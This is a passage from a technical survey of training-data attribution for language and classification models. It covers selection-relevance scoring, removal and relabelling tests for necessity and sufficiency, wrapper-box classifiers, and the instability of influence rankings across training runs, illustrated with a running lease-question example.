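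### Three ways to score a whole set

Influence scores apply to single examples, so a set of examples needs its own measurement. Schoenegger and Roth use three such measurements. Two require a small amount of training on the selected examples alone, and the third uses only stored gradients.

Prediction support measures whether the selected set makes the original output more likely than a random set does. Let θ_S be the model's parameters after a training step on the selected set S, and θ_R its parameters after a step on a random set. For input x and original output y,

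prediction support = log p(y | x; θ_S) − log p(y | x; θ_R)

If "No" has a probability of 0.84 after training on the five leases and 0.80 after training on five random documents, the prediction support is log(0.84/0.80), or about 0.05.

Prediction shift measures how far the whole set of predicted probabilities moves, in any direction. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Writing p_θ for the predictions of a model with parameters θ,

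prediction shift = JSD(p_θ, p_θ_S) − JSD(p_θ, p_θ_R)

A set that made "No" much less likely would have a large prediction shift and a negative prediction support.

Selection relevance asks how well the gradients of the selected examples, combined, reproduce the gradient of the output. Let g be the output's gradient and g₁ to g_k the gradients of the k selected examples. A program fits weights t₁ to t_k, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, to bring the weighted combination as close to g as possible. Then

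selection relevance = 10 · log₁₀( ‖g‖² / ‖g − Σ tᵢgᵢ‖² )

The unit is the decibel (dB), which measures a signal relative to its noise. At 10 dB, the squared error is a tenth of the squared length of g. At 0 dB the two are equal, as they would be for a set of blank documents with zero gradients.

The 0 dB line has a precise meaning. Write m for the weighted combination Σ tᵢgᵢ. The score is above 0 dB when ‖g − m‖² is smaller than ‖g‖². Multiplying out the square turns this into

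2 g·m > ‖m‖²

The right side cannot be negative, so g·m must be positive. A small enough training step against m then lowers the loss on the output. Any set above 0 dB therefore supports the output, at least for a very small step with the fitted weights and plain gradients.

No comparable result holds below 0 dB. Suppose g has length 1, and ten selected examples have nothing to do with the output: their gradients have length 10 and are at right angles to g and to each other. With equal weights of 1/10, each example contributes a vector of length 1, and the sum of these vectors has a squared length of 10. Adding the squared length of g gives a squared error of 11, so the score is 10 · log₁₀(1/11), or about −10.4 dB. Uneven weights would make the sum longer and lower the score.

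If the ten gradients are shrunk to a length of 0.01, the squared error falls to 1.00001 and the score rises to almost exactly 0 dB, although the examples are as irrelevant as before. If the gradients keep their length of 10 but all point in the same direction as each other, the score falls to −20.0 dB. An example whose gradient points exactly along g but is three times as long as g scores −6.0 dB, even though a small training step on it would make the output more likely. A low score can therefore mean that the examples are irrelevant, that their gradients oppose g, or that their gradients are too long.

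The scores also depend on how the weights are fitted. In an appendix, Schoenegger and Roth tried other ways of fitting them. With no constraints, 39 per cent of the weights were negative. A negative weight reverses a gradient, so a document that counted against "No" could improve the set's score, which is hard to defend when the set is supposed to show support. Every negative score in the study depends on requiring the weights to add up to 1. Without that rule, a program could set every weight to zero and reach 0 dB, so no set could score below 0 at its best weights.

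### Results for sets of ten

Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters (Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo 2 1B and Qwen2.5-0.5B). They trained LoRA layers for one pass through Tülu 3, a public collection of instructions and answers, then selected training examples for 1,000 test outputs. Two of their three selection methods, LESS and DataInf, rank examples by gradients. DataInf is an influence-function approximation designed for models fine-tuned with LoRA. The third method is the word-overlap baseline, BM25.

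They also tested AIDE, without its label groups, and DIVINE, along with a strategy of their own. This strategy starts from a shortlist of 100 examples and uses a facility location function, a standard way to choose a few items that represent many. Bhatt and colleagues give one form of it:

R(S) = Σᵤ max_v similarity(u, v)

Here u runs over the data and v over the selected examples, so the sum counts only each item's closest match in the set. A second copy of the same clause adds almost nothing. Schoenegger and Roth combine this coverage with influence and set the balance with a number λ. At λ = 0 the result is naive selection, and at λ = 1 the selection depends only on coverage within the shortlist. In their worked case, the naive set contained several very similar prompts. Only two of them remained at λ = 0.25, one at 0.5 and 0.75, and none at 1.

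These are the average selection relevance scores for sets of ten, in decibels:

| Selection rule | DataInf | LESS | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential | −22.87 | −22.28 | 22.24 |
| Most helpful | −21.52 | −21.81 | – |
| Most harmful | −22.50 | −21.79 | – |
| AIDE | −20.70 | −20.39 | 22.08 |
| DIVINE, most influential | −17.31 | −19.63 | 23.77 |
| Coverage-aware (λ = 0.5), most influential | −20.26 | −20.21 | 30.00 |
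| Coverage only (λ = 1), most influential | −19.54 | −19.28 | 15.50 |
| Random | −2.57 | −2.57 | −2.57 |
| Least influential | −0.14 | −0.14 | −1.01 |

BM25 scores are never negative, so "most influential" there means the most shared words, and the helpful and harmful rules don't apply.

With the two gradient methods, every rule that picked high-scoring examples did far worse than random selection. Only the least influential examples did better. The sign of the score hardly mattered. LESS's most helpful and most harmful sets differ by 0.02 dB, although one should support the output and the other oppose it. If selection relevance detected support at these levels, we would expect a clear gap.

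BM25 did much better, and adding coverage raised its score from 22.24 to about 30 dB, a sixfold improvement in the ratio. This makes sense geometrically, because ten relevant examples share a component along the output's gradient, while each also has parts specific to its own subject. When the examples vary, these unrelated parts partly cancel in the weighted combination. The same cancellation also improves sets with no relevance. In the example above, replacing ten identical irrelevant gradients with ten perpendicular ones raised the score from −20.0 to −10.4 dB. The gains of two to three decibels for DataInf and LESS may likewise come from cancellation among irrelevant examples.

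A few near-perfect matches could dominate the BM25 averages. DataInf's most influential sets scored −28.72 dB for OLMo 2, −24.48 dB for Qwen2.5 and −19.76 dB for Llama 3.2. These scores give the published average of −22.87 dB only if the underlying ratios are averaged before being converted to decibels. If the 1,000 outputs were averaged the same way, one output at 50 dB and 999 at 0 dB would give an average of about 20 dB. The BM25 result could therefore reflect excellent sets for some questions and mediocre ones for the rest.

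Documents that share most of their words can support opposite answers. For example, one old lease may let the tenant sublet "without the landlord's consent" while another forbids this in almost the same words. BM25 would rank the two about equally for the employee's question, even though training on the first would presumably favour the answer "Yes".

### Does selection relevance predict support?

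Schoenegger and Roth then compared selection relevance with what happened when they trained on the sets. They first checked that such a small amount of training gives a meaningful signal by using the test output itself as the selected set. In 98.49 per cent of cases, training on it raised its log-likelihood more than training on a random example did, and in 96.28 per cent it moved the predictions further. The procedure can therefore detect support when it is as strong as possible, but support from ten loosely related documents is harder to detect.

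Across all sets, selection relevance was almost uncorrelated with prediction support (0.09) and with prediction shift (0.07). Among sets above 0 dB, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.37. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that a score above 0 dB is a useful sign that training on the set will make the original output more likely. This conclusion fits the inequality for g·m.

The results are less reassuring when the methods are considered separately. Above 0 dB, the correlation with prediction support was between 0.48 and 0.53 across models for BM25 sets. For DataInf and LESS, it was negative in all six combinations of method and model, from −0.06 to −0.42, while the correlation with prediction shift was always positive. DataInf and LESS sets with a better gradient match therefore tended to change the predictions more but support the original prediction slightly less. There may be few gradient-based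 sets above 0 dB, and they may be close to that threshold, so the negative correlations may not mean much. But the overall figure of 0.58 does not show that the score can distinguish good gradient-based sets from better ones.

For sets that scored below 0 dB, prediction support was centred around zero. A set with a score of −20 dB was about as likely to raise the likelihood of the original output as to lower it, compared with a random set. This is the study's most direct evidence on whether selected examples support a different output, and it does not show that the most influential sets, despite their low scores, systematically lowered the likelihood of the original one.

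A different experiment also gives a reason not to treat poor gradient matching as lack of support. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) measures how much training on the top-ranked examples affects the likelihood of a generated sentence. Random examples had a smaller effect than those selected by any attribution method in the comparison. This doesn't contradict Schoenegger and Roth's results, because the methods and models differ, but it shows that top-ranked examples can have a larger effect than random ones when the measure is likelihood.

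### Why do the least influential examples score well?

Schoenegger and Roth explain that the least influential examples rank high because removing them from the training data should change the model least, so its original prediction is least likely to change. They consider this desirable when an explanation is meant to show supporting examples, but add that examples with large scores would suit counterfactual explanations better.

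The argument doesn't show that a document supports the "No", because removing one that has nothing to do with subletting also leaves the answer unchanged. The scores are consistent with this, since the least influential sets score −0.14 dB, which is still below the threshold at which a set beats ten blank documents.

Gradient size offers a simpler explanation, and arithmetic on the published scores supports it. If every gradient had length 1, including the output's, the error's length would be at most 2 and no set could score below −6.0 dB. Scores near −22 dB therefore require selected gradients much longer than the output's. At −22.87 dB, the error is 13.9 times as long as the output's gradient, so the weighted combination of selected gradients must be at least 12.9 times as long. If the fitted weights are the best possible, each of the ten selected gradients must also be at least that long,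 because putting all the weight on a shorter one would have reduced the error.

At such lengths, support barely changes the score. A combination 13 times as long as g scores −22.2 dB if its cosine with g is 0.2, and −22.4 dB if the cosine is −0.2. This would explain the tiny differences between the helpful and harmful sets. Ten unrelated gradients, each a little over half as long as g, would give −0.14 dB, the score of the least influential sets. Ten that were each 2.8 times as long as g would give the random score of −2.57 dB.

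Two facts are evidence against gradient size being the full explanation. First, Schoenegger and Roth rescaled the gradients before computing the influence scores, to reduce the effect of length. Long gradients therefore cannot have ranked highly just because they were long, so something else must connect a high rank with a long gradient. Second, Schoenegger and Roth report that their preliminary experiments with other constraints on the weights gave broadly similar rankings. If the weights can take any non-negative value, they can compensate for a gradient's length, and only its direction matters. If the least influential examples still had an advantage under that constraint, it would need another explanation. However, the appendix describes the fitted weights for each variant and does not give scores for each selection rule, so the size of any remaining advantage is unknown.

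Rescaling every gradient to length one before computing selection relevance would help test whether gradient size explains the least influential sets' lead. If those sets lost their lead, gradient size would be the likely cause. Publishing the lengths and cosines of the selected gradients would also help. Schoenegger and Roth leave the cause of the low scores open. They suggest that the training data may contain few truly influential examples, or that relevant examples had little effect because the model had already learned their content. BM25's success suggests that relevant examples do exist.

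Compressing the gradients is another possible source of error. To save storage, Schoenegger and Roth used random projection to reduce each gradient to 8,192 numbers. In *Select or Project*, Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth found that a well-chosen subset of a model's components preserved the information needed for a retrieval task better than random projection did. Nobody has shown how much the compression affects the ranking of selection rules.

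### Scoring the rival answer

Prediction support compares the selected set with a random set, not with the unchanged model. Suppose the probability of "No" starts at 0.80 and would fall to 0.78 after a training step on the five leases, or to 0.76 after a step on five random documents. Prediction support is then positive, about 0.03, although training on the leases made "No" less likely. Comparing with a random set removes the general effect of further training, but a claim that the leases support "No" also needs a comparison with the original 0.80.

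A fall in the original answer's likelihood doesn't show that the set supports a different decision, either. Suppose the lease model gives "No" a probability of 0.80, "Yes" 0.15 and "It depends" 0.05. After a step on the selected set, these become 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20. "No" is less likely than before, but the model still outputs it, and it is now 7 times as likely as "Yes", up from 5.3 times. The set favours "It depends", the only answer that became more likely.

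The opposite error is more serious, because the set then appears to pass. Suppose "No" rises from 0.50 to 0.52 while "Yes" rises from 0.30 to 0.40 at the expense of other answers. The original output is more likely than before, yet the model has moved closer to switching. To detect this, one has to score a rival output y′ as well and measure the change in the gap:

change in lead = [log p(y) − log p(y′)] after training − [log p(y) − log p(y′)] before training

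Here the lead falls from 0.51 to 0.26, so the set supports "Yes" more than "No". The alternative answer is obvious for a yes-or-no question, but for a longer answer someone has to write or generate a plausible one, and should choose it before seeing the results. Prediction shift cannot replace this test because it measures how far the predictions moved, not which answer gained.

Schoenegger and Roth do not report a comparison with a rival output, so their study shows that a selected set can fail to support the original output, but not how often a set would lead the model to choose another one. They also describe relevance as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. For example, the leases BM25 selected could make "No" more likely now even if they had little to do with how the model learned to answer "No".

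Their training step also differs from the lease company's model update. It starts from the checkpoint that produced the output, trains it briefly on the selected examples and measures the result. A set of examples can pass this test and still lose its effect after the company fine-tunes the model on the newer leases.

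## What happens when a model is trained without the selected examples, or on them alone?

A single training step on the five leases shows how they affect the lease model now, but not whether the model would have learned to answer "No" without them. To find that out, a developer has to train the model again, either on everything except the five leases or on those five alone. The leases were necessary if the model trained without them gives another answer, and sufficient if the model trained only on them still answers "No".

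*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines "sufficient" and "necessary" for parts of an input, such as words. A set of words is sufficient if the prediction stays within a small margin of the original when those words are fixed and the rest vary. It is necessary if averaging out those words brings the prediction within that margin of the model's average prediction. Tests on training examples usually have a weaker requirement for necessity, which is only that the answer changes when the model is trained without them.

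### Redundant documents

Suppose a simple model answers by a majority vote of the leases it has seen. Nine forbid subletting and three allow it, so the model answers "No", and the system shows the employee five of the nine. If the model is trained on those five alone, it still answers "No", so the set is sufficient. If it is trained without them, it also answers "No", by four votes to three, so the set is not necessary. The developer would have to remove seven of the nine leases to change the answer.

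A set of examples can also be necessary for an answer without being sufficient. Suppose the model answers "No" only if it was trained on at least three leases that forbid subletting, and the training data contain exactly three. Removing any one of them changes the answer, but training on only one doesn't produce it.

Both cases probably occur in language models. *On Support Samples of Next Word Prediction* (2025) found that some predictions had support from many training samples and others from only a few. So if the lease model still answers "No" when trained without the five leases, the explanation may be wrong, or the training data may contain other examples like them.

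### Training on the selected examples alone

In *IAEval*, Gu, Shen and colleagues (2023) ran the sufficiency test on text classifiers built from RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. For each test item, they trained a new classifier on the 100 highest-ranked training examples and checked whether it gave the same label as the classifier trained on all the data. They compared three ranking methods. Feature similarity compares the model's internal representations of the test item and a training example, and gradient similarity compares their gradients in the final layer. Representer points split the model's output into a sum with one term per training example.

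These are the percentages of labels that the new classifiers reproduced:

| Task | Feature similarity | Gradient similarity | Representer points | Random 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (English film reviews) | 98.6 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 28.0 |
| MNLI (English, does one sentence follow from another) | 98.4 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 32.6 |
| Chnsenticorp (Chinese reviews) | 100 | 100 | 93.0 | 55.8 |
| LCQMC (Chinese, do two questions mean the same) | 97.8 | 98.0 | 65.0 | 47.4 |

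The random score of 28 per cent on SST-2 is surprisingly low, since guessing between the task's two labels would score about 50. The likely reason is how Gu and colleagues chose the test items. They trained five classifiers on 100 random examples each and dropped every item that at least four of them got right, because a pretrained model might handle such items without any training examples. The remaining items are mostly ones that classifiers trained on 100 random examples get wrong, and the baseline is also such a classifier.

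There is a bigger worry about labels. A classifier trained on 100 reviews that all have the label "positive" will learn to answer "positive" to everything, so it would pass this test whatever the reviews said. Gradient similarity favours such sets. In the final layer, an example's gradient is its prediction error multiplied by its features. With two labels, the errors have the same direction if the labels match and opposite directions if they differ, so

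gradient similarity = cos(features) if the labels match, and −cos(features) if they differ

An example with the other label can rank high only if its features point away from those of the test item. Examples with the same label as the test item probably also have more similar features, because fine-tuning tends to group texts by label.

IAEval gives no label counts for the selected sets, but another of its results fits this suspicion. Gu and colleagues also trained classifiers on sets of ten examples from different parts of the ranking. On SST-2, with feature similarity, classifiers trained on high-ranked sets beat those trained on low-ranked sets by 91.7 percentage points on average, so the latter can have reproduced at most 8.3 per cent of the labels on average. Training on examples with the opposite label would make a classifier wrong that consistently, but training on irrelevant examples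 wouldn't.

A fairer baseline would be 100 random examples that all have the predicted label. Without it, the scores near 100 per cent are weak evidence that the content of the examples matters. The new classifiers also gave their answers much lower probabilities. On SST-2, even with the best methods, the probability of the original label was about 0.30 lower than in the full classifier.

Gu and colleagues did run one test in which training examples with only one label would not have been enough. They pooled the top ten examples for each of 500 test items and trained one classifier on the pool. When the examples were chosen by feature similarity, the classifier reached 91.6 per cent accuracy on SST-2, against 95.0 per cent with the full data. They did not compare this with training on 5,000 random examples, which might also have been enough to learn the task.

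Representer points did badly on LCQMC because the same small share of training examples ranked high for almost every input, the outlier problem that Barshan and colleagues described. In a sample of 100 of these examples, 26 had the wrong label, compared with 5 in a random sample.

The same fault gave representer points the best score for what IAEval calls stability, the overlap between the examples selected for similar inputs. On LCQMC the overlap was 44 per cent, against 1.2 per cent for the other two methods. IAEval measures stability by comparing two inputs to one model, so the score doesn't show whether an explanation would survive a change to the model.

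### The smallest set whose removal changes the answer

Researchers usually test whether selected training examples are necessary by removing them and retraining the model. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, instead searched for the smallest set whose removal would flip a prediction. They used logistic regression with two labels, where influence estimates work well.

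The basic algorithm estimates how much the predicted probability would change without each training example, sorts the examples from largest change to smallest, and adds up the changes until the probability would cross the decision threshold. Suppose "No" has a probability of 0.80 and the largest estimated drops are 0.12, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04. Removing three examples brings the estimate to 0.52 and removing four brings it to 0.48, so the algorithm returns those four. A developer then retrains the model without them to check whether the prediction actually changes.

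An improved version adjusts the parameters as if the set had been removed from the training data, recalculates the estimates and looks for a smaller set within the first one. It took 2.3 rounds on average. For film reviews, with word counts as features, it reduced the average set from 247 to 151 of the 6,920 training examples.

How often this worked depended on the task. When film reviews were represented by word counts, the improved search found a set for 78 per cent of them, and retraining flipped essentially all of those predictions. For tweets represented by BERT, a neural language model, it found a set for 90 per cent, but retraining flipped only 68 per cent of the predictions. For essay grading, it found a set for about one essay in ten.

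The search can have a low success rate even though almost every prediction has some set of training examples whose removal would flip it. Deleting every example with the predicted label, for instance, leaves the classifier only the other label to learn. The search misses such sets because it adds up separate estimates, which become less accurate as the set grows.

Some sets contained a single example. One review praised a film for transcending its "sex drugs and show tunes plot", but the classifier wrongly labelled the review negative. Training without one negative review, which complained of a "melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy", would have corrected the mistake. Yang, Jain and Wallace suggest that people could use such sets to contest a decision by arguing that the examples in them are irrelevant or mislabelled.

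### Set size as a measure of fragility

The size of the smallest set shows how much the training data would have to change before the answer changed. If removing one lease turns "No" into "Yes", the answer depended on whether that lease happened to be collected, whereas an answer that changes only after 300 are removed has plenty of redundant support. The model's confidence is only a partial guide to this, since Yang, Jain and Wallace found high-probability predictions that removing a small set of examples would have overturned.

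A small set that passes the retraining check proves that the answer was fragile, but finding only a large set leaves robustness unproven, because the search may have missed a smaller one. *Most Influential Subset Selection* shows that such searches can fail even in linear regression.

Which examples belong to the set is less certain than how many do. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) gives an exact search for a restricted class of problems. On benchmark datasets, the usual step-by-step search found sets with close to the greatest possible influence, but it often chose different examples from the exact search. Yang, Jain and Wallace warn that several distinct sets may each flip the same prediction, and that the set may depend on the random seed. An employee who sees one such set may therefore not be seeing the only explanation.

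### Relabelling instead of removing

*Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023) changes the labels of the chosen examples instead of removing them. This takes fewer examples, because each one stops supporting the old answer and starts supporting the new one. In the vote among twelve leases, reversing four is enough, while removal takes seven. On hate speech data, relabelling needed 49 examples on average and the improved removal search needed 412.

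The paper's abstract says that relabelling fewer than 2 per cent of the training points can always flip a prediction. The results are weaker than that. Across the tasks, retraining flipped between 39 and 87 per cent of the test predictions. These are the percentages for classifiers that used BERT features:

| Task | Removal: set found | Removal: prediction flipped | Relabelling: set found | Relabelling: prediction flipped |
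|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 79 | 72 | 100 | 73 |
| Essays | 9 | 8 | 76 | 39 |
| Hate speech | 53 | 44 | 99 | 86 |
| Tweets | 90 | 68 | 100 | 68 |

The removal figures come from Yang, Jain and Wallace, and the relabelling figures come from Yang, Xu and Yu. Relabelling found many more sets, but a larger share of them failed the check.

Yang, Xu and Yu also found that set size, the number of training examples that must be relabelled to flip a prediction, can reveal bad data before accuracy does. When they gave wrong labels to up to 30 per cent of the training examples, accuracy hardly fell, but set size dropped clearly.

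Relabelling the selected examples shows how the model would behave if they had the opposite labels, but not how it would behave without them, so it doesn't test whether they were necessary. It also needs a fixed list of labels. For a generative model, the closest equivalent is to rewrite the answer in a training example.

### Wrapper boxes

Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, avoided the need for influence estimates by changing the classifier. They kept a trained neural network as a way of turning texts into lists of numbers, and replaced its final layer with a simple method that decides by training examples:

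- Nearest neighbours gives a text the majority label of the k most similar training examples.
- A decision tree sorts the text into a group by a series of rules, and the training examples in that group vote.
- L-means groups the training examples into a few clusters and uses the majority label of the closest one.

The examples that vote are the explanation, so nobody has to estimate whether they mattered. Across three neural networks and two tasks, accuracy changed only slightly, from a loss of 2.8 per cent to a gain of 1.0 per cent. But in one case there was a larger loss that accuracy did not reflect. When decision trees were used on a toxicity task, recall (the share of toxic statements caught) fell by as much as 11.9 per cent.

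Using nearest neighbours also made the removal search exact. On both tasks, Su and colleagues found a set of training examples for every test item, and removing the set always flipped the prediction. The median set size was 211 for toxicity and 77.5 for a much larger task about whether one sentence follows from another. On that second task, which has three labels, the earlier removal algorithms proposed a set for about 90 per cent of items, but fewer than 1 per cent of predictions flipped. Su and colleagues think this is because the algorithms were designed for two labels.

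The neighbours that vote are sufficient to determine the answer but often not necessary. If a developer removes them, the next nearest examples vote instead, and these often have the same label.

A wrapper box's explanations apply to its own decisions, which may differ from those of the original neural network. The network also learned its representations from all the training data, including the examples that the developer later removes. The test therefore measures the effect of removing the examples from the wrapper box, but not the effect of training the neural network without them. The removal and relabelling studies with BERT features have a similar limitation, because they retrained only the classifier on top.

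Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, applied a related design to text generation. Their model builds each next-token prediction from a few learned prototypes, each close to a group of training passages, plus a remainder that the prototypes do not explain. In models of up to 1.6 billion parameters, average accuracy on standard tests was at most 2.5 percentage points lower than that of ordinary models. A developer can switch off a prototype and immediately see how the prediction changes. But this removes part of the finished model, whereas a model trained without a particular passage might still have learned a similar prototype.

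### Why generative models are harder to test

Most of this work dates from 2023 and concerns classifiers that are small by the standards of 2026. The same tests are much harder on a large generative model, most obviously because retraining one takes so much compute. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *DATE-LM* that even approximate versions of leave-one-out evaluation require hundreds of retrained models.

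*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) points out that the randomness of training also makes leave-one-out results a noisy standard for judging attribution methods. Open-ended answers have no labels to compare before and after retraining, so if the retrained lease model writes "Only with written permission" where the old one wrote "No", someone has to decide whether the answer has changed.

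Testing whether the selected examples are sufficient is harder still, because a language model trained from scratch on five leases would not learn English. A developer can fine-tune a pretrained model on them, but that model may already answer "No" before it sees any lease, and then any set would look sufficient. Even a large set of supporting examples may not be enough. *On Support Samples of Next Word Prediction* reports that training always needed a few examples from outside the supporting group. The outside examples were more useful for learning the model's internal representations, while the supporting ones were more useful for learning the final prediction.

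### Removal tests from 2025 and 2026

Jiao and colleagues could run a removal test because they fine-tuned on small datasets. They planted false facts in the training data of three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, for example by replacing "Italy" with "Canada" in half of the relevant examples. They then collected test questions on which a model gave the planted answer every time, removed the ten top-ranked training examples for each entity, and fine-tuned again. The planted answer then appeared in 1 to 13 per cent of cases when the examples were ranked by GradSim, which compares gradients, and in 18 to 27 per cent when they were ranked by BM25, the word-overlap baseline.

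A companion test used true facts, each supported by ten examples in the training data. BM25 ranked 78 to 87 per cent of these examples in its top 50, while LESS, a gradient method, ranked only 4 to 17 per cent there. Yet models retrained without LESS's top ten examples gave the right answer less often (29 to 37 per cent of the time) than models retrained without BM25's top ten (36 to 49 per cent). So the examples that state a fact may not be the ones the answer depends on most. Alternatively, LESS may have picked examples that many answers depend on. The reported results do not include a control with random removals, which would help to distinguish the two explanations.

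*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* describes a better controlled experiment with a much larger training set. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, the researchers ranked the training sentences by influence, set aside those that contained the pattern directly, and removed the top 60,000 of the rest, about 2.5 per cent of the data. They then trained models from scratch with the same starting values and data order. As a control, they instead removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency.

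Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than the control did for every pattern and every set of starting values, by a median of about 12 percentage points. It also lowered accuracy more than removing the sentences that BM25 chose. Removing the sentences for one pattern lowered accuracy on other patterns by a median of only 0.3 points. Accuracy on sentences with "only" was 82 per cent but fragile, and removing the influential sentences lowered it by 42 points more than the control did.

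This is good evidence that influence scores can find necessary training data for a generative model. But the models had only 67 million parameters, and the experiment still took 270 training runs and about 5,700 hours of GPU time. The 60,000 sentences are also too many for anyone to read as an explanation.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, got much weaker results from fine-tuning four larger models (1 to 7 billion parameters). They looked for training examples that made a model more or less likely to decline unanswerable questions, then deleted them or doubled their weight. They too changed 2.5 per cent of the data and kept its order fixed. The effects were unstable and sometimes went in the wrong direction, but rewriting the answers in the same examples had a strong effect.

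The difference may come from pretraining. A model trained from scratch can learn a grammatical pattern only from the sentences it is given, while a fine-tuned model may already have learned when to decline. But one study measured choices between two fixed sentences and the other measured free answers, so pretraining may not fully explain the difference.

All three studies measured average behaviour over many test items. The employee's question is about a single answer, and retraining one model would not answer it, because a new random seed alone might change the model's output. A developer would need to train several models with the five leases and several without them, then compare how often each group answers "No". If nine out of ten models trained with the leases answer "No" and eight out of ten trained without them do, the difference could easily be chance.

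## Would the same examples be chosen if the model were trained again?

To tell how fine-tuning changed its explanation, the lease company needs to know how much the explanation would have changed anyway. It could find out by retraining the model in the same way on the same documents, with a different random seed. In an experiment with small classifiers of handwritten digits, the top tenths of the rankings of training examples from two runs shared between 17 and 84 per cent of their examples, depending on the attribution method and on which random choices differed. There is less evidence for language models, but it also gives reason not to trust a ranking from one run.

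### A trained model is a random draw

The random seed sets the starting values and the data order, so runs with different seeds end at different parameters, even if the finished models give mostly the same answers. A company's model is therefore one draw from a distribution of models it could have had.

An influence score depends on the finished model's parameters, so it also varies randomly between training runs. In the one-parameter model, the same training example scored 0.6 when the parameter was 3 and 0.2 when it was 4. If half of all runs ended at each value, the average score would be 0.4, which no single run would produce. The five leases on file scored highest in one run but might not in another.

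Fixing the seed, as Ilyas and Engstrom did for MAGIC, makes the scores repeatable, but only for that run.

### How much do rankings change?

Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained a small network on 1,000 images to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They varied one source of randomness at a time and ranked the training images by influence for each of 200 test images. They then measured the percentage of the top tenth that two models shared. Two random rankings would share about 10 per cent.

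TracIn, one of the methods, multiplies the gradients of the training and test examples at each saved checkpoint and adds up the results. The last column compares scores averaged over one set of 20 models with scores averaged over another set of 20.

| Method | New starting values | New data order | Both new | Both new, averaged over 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 19 | 17 | 17 | 26 |
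| Influence functions | 26 | 33 | 29 | 29 |
| TracIn | 56 | 79 | 62 | 82 |
| Representer points | 62 | 84 | 68 | 93 |
| Gradient dot product | 59 | 82 | 58 | 87 |
| Gradient cosine | 55 | 71 | 62 | 89 |

The networks were at least 95 per cent accurate, so they must have given most test images the same label from run to run. In most of these cases, then, the explanation changed even though the output stayed the same.

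The first row is the most important because leave-one-out retraining involves no approximation. The images with the largest effect in one run mostly differed from those with the largest effect in another. More accurate estimates wouldn't solve this, since the true effect of removing an image also depends on the run.

Correlations over the whole ranking can make a method look more stable than it is. On a second dataset, of handwritten letters, gradient cosine's rankings from models with different starting values had a rank correlation of 0.82, but the top tenths of those rankings shared only 35 per cent of their images. The overlap is more relevant because an explanation shows only the top few examples.

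Averaging over 20 models helped most methods but not influence functions. Karthikeyan and Søgaard noticed that small changes in damping altered the influence scores a lot, which may be part of the reason. A repeatable ranking can also be wrong. Representer points had the highest overlap in the table, but they failed a test in which the researchers marked some letters and gave them wrong labels. Even after averaging, the method did not identify those letters as the reason the network mislabelled similarly marked test images.

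*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) treats each score as a random variable and finds that only some pairs of training and test examples have reliable scores. These pairs were more common with small datasets and fixed starting values. The paper concludes that attribution cannot be used where no such pairs exist.

### Moving one example

Moving a single example in the training order can change its influence score. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, trained a small network on the same subset of MNIST digits in two orders that differed only in the positions of the first two images from one class. One of these images received a high influence score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later.

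To measure this instability across many runs, Panda and colleagues used the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of examples two sets share divided by the number of different examples in the two sets together. Their consistency score is the average over all pairs of runs:

consistency = average of |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose three runs select the leases {A, B, C, D, E}, {A, B, C, F, G} and {A, B, F, H, I}. The first and second sets share three of their seven distinct leases, an overlap of 0.43, and so do the second and third. The first and third share two of eight, or 0.25. The consistency score is the average of the three overlaps, 0.37. It ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets.

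Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all had low consistency when Panda and colleagues shuffled the data with different seeds. Their own method, f-INE, was much more consistent. TRAK compresses gradients by random projection and then corrects for similarities among them.

The result for TracIn looks worse than the 79 per cent that Karthikeyan and Søgaard found for a new data order. Part of the difference comes from the measure, because two equal-sized lists that share 79 per cent of their members have a Jaccard overlap of 0.65. The version of TracIn also matters. When Karthikeyan and Søgaard tested a version that follows every training step instead of using saved checkpoints, the overlap for a new data order was 19 per cent.

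### Can one tell the two kinds of run apart?

Averaging each score over many runs is an obvious remedy, but it can hide important differences. Panda and colleagues describe two harmful training examples, each of which raises accuracy by an average of 0.1 per cent when removed. Removing the first produces that gain every time, while removing the second produces a gain of 1 per cent, but only with probability 0.1.

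Which example has more influence depends on the developer's goal. A developer who plans to retrain once should probably remove the first example, because removing the second would most likely have no effect. A developer who plans to train 20 models and keep the best should remove the second, because there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of them gains the full 1 per cent.

Panda and colleagues replace the average with a test. For example, someone could flip a coin to decide whether to include an old lease in the training data, train the model, and show an analyst only a measurement of the result, such as the loss on "No". The analyst would then have to guess whether the lease was in the data. The easier it is to guess correctly, the more influence the lease has.

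The analyst can make two kinds of error. Let α be the chance of deciding that the lease was left out when it was in fact included, and β the chance of the opposite mistake. A stricter rule lowers α but raises β, so the full answer is a curve that gives the lowest possible β for each α. If the curve has the same shape as the one for two bell curves of equal width, a single number sums it up:

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

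Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. μ is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, and its sign gives the direction of the effect. If the analyst can only guess, both error rates can be 50 per cent and μ is 0. If both can be as low as 16 per cent, μ is about 2.

Panda and colleagues prove that the curve approaches this shape when training consists of many similar steps that each reveal little, much as a sum of many small random numbers approaches a bell curve. Examples can then be ranked by μ. But the ambiguity can remain in practice. An effect that appears in only one run out of ten doesn't look like a shifted bell curve, and using μ for such an example would hide the problem.

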